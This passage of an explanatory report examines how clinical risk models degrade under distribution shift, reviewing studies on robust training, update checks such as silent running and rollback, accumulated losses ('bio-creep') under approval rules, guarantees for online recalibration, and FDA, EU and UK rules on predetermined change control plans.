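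In the same study, a model's performance at academic hospitals kept getting worse as the researchers fine-tuned it on more data from community hospitals. In an emergency, a network that updates a shared model mainly on data from its hardest-hit hospitals could also make the model perform worse at the others. Subasri and colleagues report the effect of their pandemic updates only for all patients together, so it is unclear whether every patient group benefited.

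The mix of patients also changes gradually over the years. Among intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, the share listed as white fell from 75% in 2008–2010 to 61% in 2017–2019. Refitting a model on all records up to 2016 would use data in which the share is 68%. Refitting on only recent records follows such a change faster but leaves fewer patients in the smaller groups.

There is no standard way to repair a model affected by distribution shift. Schrouff and colleagues (2022) studied two medical applications in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift*. They argue that the success of any remedy for lost fairness depends strongly on the structure of the shift, and they propose statistical tests to identify that structure first. At a minimum, a hospital can compare the old and new versions of a model within each large patient group before switching.

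### Training for robustness in advance

A model that needed no updates would avoid all these dangers. Several training methods are designed to produce such a model by finding patterns that held in every past period, which may also hold in the future. Some train the model to represent patients from different years in the same way. Another gives extra weight to whichever period the model predicts worst.

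Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested five such methods on the Boston intensive care records. Four hours after admission, the models predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. Sepsis predictions worsened most as the models aged. On patients from 2017–2019, a model trained normally on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.09 lower than one trained on 2017–2019 data. Of the 11 sepsis cases in every 100 admissions, the older model missed an estimated one more in 2017–2019 than it had in 2008–2010.

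Models trained with the special methods on data from 2008–2016 did no better overall than models trained the ordinary way on the same years. For some versions, the researchers added data from up to 1,500 recent patients, without their outcomes, but this made no meaningful difference. When the researchers tuned the methods, they tended to arrive at settings that barely affected training, and stronger settings didn't help.

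Ordinary training on data from 2008–2016 raised AUROC by up to 0.049 compared with training on 2008–2010 alone. Training on data from the test period, 2017–2019, raised it by as much as a further 0.071, though this advantage sometimes disappeared for predictions of death and ventilation. This second gain is an upper limit, because a hospital can't train a model on future patients.

These results concern slow change in ordinary years. The records stop in 2019 and, to protect privacy, give only a three-year range for each patient, so they can't be used to study the effects of a season or an epidemic. For a sudden shock, the nearest evidence comes from Munich, where Kagerbauer and colleagues found that none of their precautions in training prevented the decline of surgical mortality models in the first wave. A plausible explanation for both results is that a method can identify what stayed constant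 between past periods but can't predict what a new event will change.

Robust inputs have a better record than robust training methods. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of intensive care patients in which a new records system caused a sharp drop in AUROC. Grouping the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that old and new codes for the same measurement matched, and training on the full history removed most of that drop. They also cite a study of severe COVID-19 in which features based on clinical concepts were more robust over time than raw ones. Grouping entries by concept protects a model against changes in how staff record a patient's condition. If the disease itself changes what a measurement implies, the model still has to learn the new relation from patients' outcomes.

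## Limits on clinical models that keep learning

A model that keeps learning goes through many updates, and each one can do harm. A hospital or manufacturer can reduce this risk by holding back every new version until it passes a series of checks. But the checks take time, and an emergency may end before a useful update passes them all.

### Five checks and what they cost

Suppose a hospital updates a model every month. The outcome takes 30 days to observe, and about 100 patients a month have it.

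| Check | Failure it prevents | Delay in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside the current model | A version that works on old records but not on live data | About nine weeks |
| Fixed tests on past winters and emergencies | A version that has forgotten conditions missing from recent data | Hours |
| A limit on how far predictions can move | A jump caused by faulty data or a few unusual patients | One extra monthly update if the true odds double |
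| Approval by a named person | A version that fits the numbers but makes no clinical sense | One to three days |
| Rollback to the previous version | Continued harm from a bad update | None before launch |

In silent running, the new version scores the same patients as the current one, but clinicians see only the current version's scores. The hospital needs about 110 patients with the outcome to tell a sensitivity of 70% from one of 80% fairly reliably. Those patients take about five weeks to arrive, and it takes another 30 days to learn the last outcomes. Even if the new version is ready on the first day of a three-month emergency, this leaves about a month in which it could help.

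The comparison also unfairly favors a new version that flags different patients from the current model. When the current model correctly flags a patient and treatment prevents the predicted event, the alert can look false.

Fixed tests guard against forgetting. Guan and colleagues point out that forgetting affects both the old cases and future patients who resemble them. The test records could include several complete years, the spring of 2020 and a computer outage, and developers must never train on them. The tests run quickly, but they can block an update that the hospital needs. If fever has become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, a version that has learned this will miss more cases in records from 2018. Its score alone can't show whether it has forgotten something useful or adapted correctly. The hospital could accept a lower score on the old records for a version with an expiry date.

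Repeated testing also lets bad versions through by luck. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing and the developer submits twelve, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%, assuming the results are independent. New patients provide a further test, because the developer can't have tuned the model to their data.

A limit on movement might allow each update to multiply a patient's predicted odds by no more than 1.5. In the earlier example, where the odds rose by a factor of 2.09, the model would need two updates to catch up. A tenfold rise would take six. But twelve updates in the same direction could multiply the predicted odds by about 130, so the hospital also needs a limit on the total change since the last version that experts fully reviewed.

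The person who approves an update needs to know what has changed in the hospital. During the blood culture shortage of 2024, for example, a retrained model could have learned to treat any blood culture as a strong sign of infection. This version would have looked better in a statistical test on data from the shortage, but it would have overestimated risk once the bottles were back in stock. An approver who knew about the shortage could have rejected it. The approver also needs a deputy, since an emergency may keep either of them busy elsewhere.

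Rolling back an update takes minutes if the old version is still running in the background. The hospital must restore the old version's alert threshold and data links along with its parameters. However, rollback only repairs damage that the update caused, and the old version may be just as wrong if the patients have changed.

Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose numerical triggers for investigating, recalibrating, retraining and rolling back a model. One trigger is the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each group now with the share in an earlier period:

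PSI = Σ (current share − earlier share) × ln(current share / earlier share)

The researchers recommend an investigation when the population stability index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. When the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% in the spring of 2020, the index calculated from two groups, patients with and without an alert, was about 0.12. That would have led to an investigation but not to retraining, although dividing the patients into more groups could have given a higher value. The researchers proposed these thresholds themselves and advise each institution to adjust them.

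### How acceptable updates add up to a worse model

A model that is updated repeatedly can get steadily worse even if every update passes its test. The usual test allows a small loss of accuracy, called a non-inferiority margin, because requiring proof of improvement on every measure would block many useful changes. If each version only has to come within the margin of the one before it, these losses can accumulate. Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the same problem in a series of trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last.

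Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how individually acceptable updates can together make a model worse. They used a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each proposal was within the margin, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

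They compared several approval rules in this simulation and in others. In one simulation, the proposals first improved, then alternately got worse and better. In another, the developer kept retraining a model on a growing set of records, so most proposals were improvements. The table shows average sensitivity over 50 runs.

| Approval rule | Proposals get worse: final sensitivity | Proposals vary: final sensitivity | Growing data: sensitivity over the whole run |
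|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

When the proposed updates got worse, comparing each one only with the latest approved version led to about nine approvals per run. Sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven percentage points, which would lower positive predictive value from 29% to 22% for an outcome that affects 10% of patients.

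Comparing with the original version prevented most of this loss but did poorly when the proposals varied. Once the model had improved well beyond the original, it could lose most of that improvement and still pass the comparison.

The strictest rule did reasonably well in both cases. It compares each proposal with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals. In these simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is old enough.

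Stricter update rules delay improvement. With growing data, all the rules that allowed updates reached a final sensitivity of about 95%, but the strictest rule took longer to get there. Its sensitivity over the whole run was almost ten points lower than when every update was accepted automatically. Never updating was far worse than either.

These error limits assume that the ranking of the versions stays fairly constant. In another simulation, each version's accuracy rose and fell in a wave, and the proposed versions were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The strictest rule approved about 0.8 updates per run, and sensitivity over the whole run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without updates. A hospital could make the same mistake in winter, because a version that suits January patients may beat the current one every January and still do worse over the year.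 Testing on complete past years would help, but no past year can show how the versions would rank in a new epidemic.

Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is stable before using their method. They also suggest that experts could analyse the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates in between.

### What online recalibration guarantees

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a different method, with a guarantee that holds for any kind of shift. The method recalibrates a model after each new outcome or small batch of outcomes, starting close to the original model and moving away from it as evidence accumulates.

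The guarantee concerns a measure of error called log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient who has the outcome after a predicted risk of 10% adds 2.3 to the total. After a predicted risk of 50%, the same patient adds only 0.7. Over T patients, the updated model's average loss can exceed the locked model's by at most an amount that grows and shrinks roughly with

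(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

where d is the number of parameters that the method re-estimates. With an intercept and a slope, d is 2, and the expression equals 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.003 after 5,000. Adding ten patient variables raises it to 0.090 after 500 patients. The method therefore offers much less protection when it can change many parameters. Developers can tighten the limit by keeping the updates closer to the original model, but the model then adapts more slowly.

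The guarantee covers only the average loss. Suppose the locked model's average loss is 0.5 and the hospital allows the updated model's to be 5% higher, or 0.025 more per patient. Over 500 patients, this allows 12.5 in extra loss. All of it could fall on 50 patients in one week of an emergency, raising their average loss from 0.5 to 0.75, without breaking the guarantee. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the updated model can do worse than the locked one for a time.

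The guarantee also does not apply within each patient group unless the hospital runs a separate copy of the method for each one. In a simulation where 20% of patients belonged to a minority group, one shared correction left the minority with more than three times the calibration error of the majority. A correction that accounted for group reduced the ratio to about two, partly because it made the majority's predictions slightly worse.

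The method also needs the true outcome of every prediction, and the prediction must not affect that outcome. Many hospital alerts don't meet these conditions, because outcomes become known late or treatment changes them. The researchers suggest waiting until missed diagnoses have been discovered, or withholding the prediction for a random group of patients, but they consider the second option difficult.

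They tested the method by predicting diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in 108,002 admissions to the University of California, San Francisco's hospitals from June 2012 to December 2020. Recalibration alone cut a measure of calibration error from 1.53 to as little as 0.45, where 0 is perfect. Combining the original model with one refitted on all earlier records raised AUROC from 0.904 to 0.925. Refitting without the safeguard did almost as well on AUROC, at 0.924, but had larger calibration errors. The data include most of 2020, but the researchers measured performance over four periods of about 26,000 admissions each, so a brief failure in spring 2020 would hardly affect the results.

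*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) adds the option of abstaining. The method learns how readily to approve updates and abstains more when performance often drops. The developer first sets a penalty for abstaining, and the method keeps the average error below that penalty plus a small margin. If the penalty is 0.20 and the margin is 0.05, the average error can't exceed 0.25.

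Unlike the guarantee for online recalibration, this one requires the data to change by no more than a fixed amount between periods. A developer would probably have set that amount using data from ordinary years, and the changes in spring 2020 could easily have exceeded it. A model can also satisfy the guarantee by never making a prediction, so the guarantee is useful only if the hospital can cope without predictions, which may be harder in an emergency.

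### American rules on changes planned in advance

Many medical devices, including many that consist only of software, need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A significant change to a device normally requires another submission. Manufacturers can avoid this for certain changes by setting them out in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA describes such a plan as having three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

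Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make each authorised change without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the latest guidance on these plans. It was published in August 2025, after an earlier final version in December 2024. Its examples of what a protocol should cover fall under four headings: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA describes the recommendations as nonbinding.

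According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, a plan should list a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A general promise to keep the model accurate isn't enough. Healthcare Dive reports that changes must also stay within the device's intended use, and that the manufacturer should state whether every site will receive the same change. Updates for individual sites could suit hospitals with different seasons or a local disaster, but the manufacturer would have to monitor many versions, each with fewer patients.

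The guidance covers both changes that need a human decision and changes that the software makes automatically, which the National Law Review equates with continuous learning. A manufacturer can therefore ask for permission to let a device update itself.

Manufacturers should assess the risks of each change alone and in combination with the others, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025). This could reveal bio-creep, but only if the assessment considers many rounds of retraining rather than one.

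Bio-creep could also spread from one product to the next, because manufacturers bring many new devices to the American market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory specialists, reports that a device changed under a plan can serve as the comparison for a new device once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. The agency could notice accumulated losses in performance during that review.

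There is less official guidance on what to do when a deployed device performs worse over time. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how manufacturers and hospitals measure performance in use, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond to a decline. It noted that many devices undergo mainly retrospective tests or comparisons with static benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated that the request proposed no new policy, and none of the questions mentions seasons or emergencies.

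### European and British rules

If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires its provider to eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, or to reduce them as far as possible. This rule could cover the earlier example of follow-up appointments, in which each version of the model learned from outcomes that the previous version had changed.

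Article 43 resembles the American plans. If a provider fixes a change in advance and documents it at the first conformity assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification. Other changes may require a new assessment.

Rotalinti and colleagues expect the EU AI Act to treat AI medical devices as high-risk. They say its phased introduction ends in August 2027, but lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

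The expert group's paper, which is advice rather than law in the UK, recommends judging a shift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A sudden, large shift in a diagnostic or triage model may justify suspending the model, investigating urgently or notifying the authorities, while a small, gradual one may need only closer monitoring and planned recalibration. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for monitoring, and regulators usually rely on audits and reporting duties instead of watching each device themselves.

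The group suggests setting warning and action thresholds in advance but gives no general numbers, because the acceptable risk depends on how the model is used. Its illustration of drift includes sudden, gradual and low-level drift but not drift that recurs every year, so a hospital that followed it literally could treat each winter as a new event. The group also warns that a shift may disadvantage some patients, and so breach data protection or equality law, even if the average risk to safety is small.

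### Devices that learn in use and models outside the rules

When Feng and colleagues studied bio-creep in 2019, the FDA authorised only locked algorithms. Its present guidance allows automatic updates, but it remains unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously in use. The FDA had listed 1,016 AI devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues, but this count doesn't show whether any of them keep learning, because a device can use machine learning during development and stay locked afterwards. A manufacturer with an authorised plan may also choose to release occasional updates that its staff have tested.

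Some hospital models fall outside medical device rules. American law does not count software for the administrative support of a health facility as a device, so a model that only forecasts visits or bed use generally needs no FDA authorisation. The law also excludes some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, among other conditions. It is less clear whether a sepsis score meets the review condition. A nurse can look at a patient's vital signs and laboratory values, but can't easily check how a model combined 66 features into one number.

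RAPS reports that only products that need FDA authorisation can have an FDA change control plan. For models that don't need authorisation, no regulator approves updates beforehand, so the hospital has to arrange its own checks.

### A 2019 plan in the pandemic

Suppose that in 2019 a manufacturer had obtained permission to update a hospital risk model in three ways. It could multiply all predicted odds by a factor between 0.5 and 2, retrain the model on recent records with the same inputs, and match new codes in the records to existing ones. The table shows how far this plan could have helped with changes like those that hospitals faced during the pandemic.

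| What changed | Possible remedy | Would the plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, as among the veterans between 2016 and 2020 | Multiply the odds by 0.78 | Yes |
| Staff began to use a new complaint category for COVID-19 | Match it to an existing category | Yes, but the match might be poor |
| Fever became a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis | Retrain with the same inputs | Yes, but the new version might fail tests on older records |
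| Hospitals obtained a test for the virus | Add the result as an input | No |
| Doctors wanted to predict deaths from COVID-19 | Build a model for a new purpose | No |

The plan could cover the first three changes even if the manufacturer didn't foresee COVID-19, as long as it foresaw that outcome rates, codes and the meaning of symptoms can change. But retraining requires outcome data as well as permission, and few hospitals had enough data in April 2020.

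A broader plan could let the manufacturer add any useful laboratory test as an input. This would cover the virus test but conflict with the requirement for a few specific changes, because nobody can predict how accurate or common an unknown test will be. Al-Horani and Tadesse similarly argue that change control plans work for bounded changes but work poorly for unpredictable ones.

Testing is another obstacle. A 2019 protocol could have required good results on past flu seasons, the H1N1 pandemic and records with missing values. A version that passed would be safer in some emergencies, but the manufacturer still wouldn't know how it would perform with a disease that behaves differently. The only way to find out would be to run it silently on the new patients, which brings back the delay of several weeks.

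A plan can still help when none of its authorised changes fits. It can require the manufacturer to tell hospitals that the model is no longer reliable for certain patients, and name the person who must do so. Hospitals can then restrict or pause the model while the manufacturer prepares a new submission.
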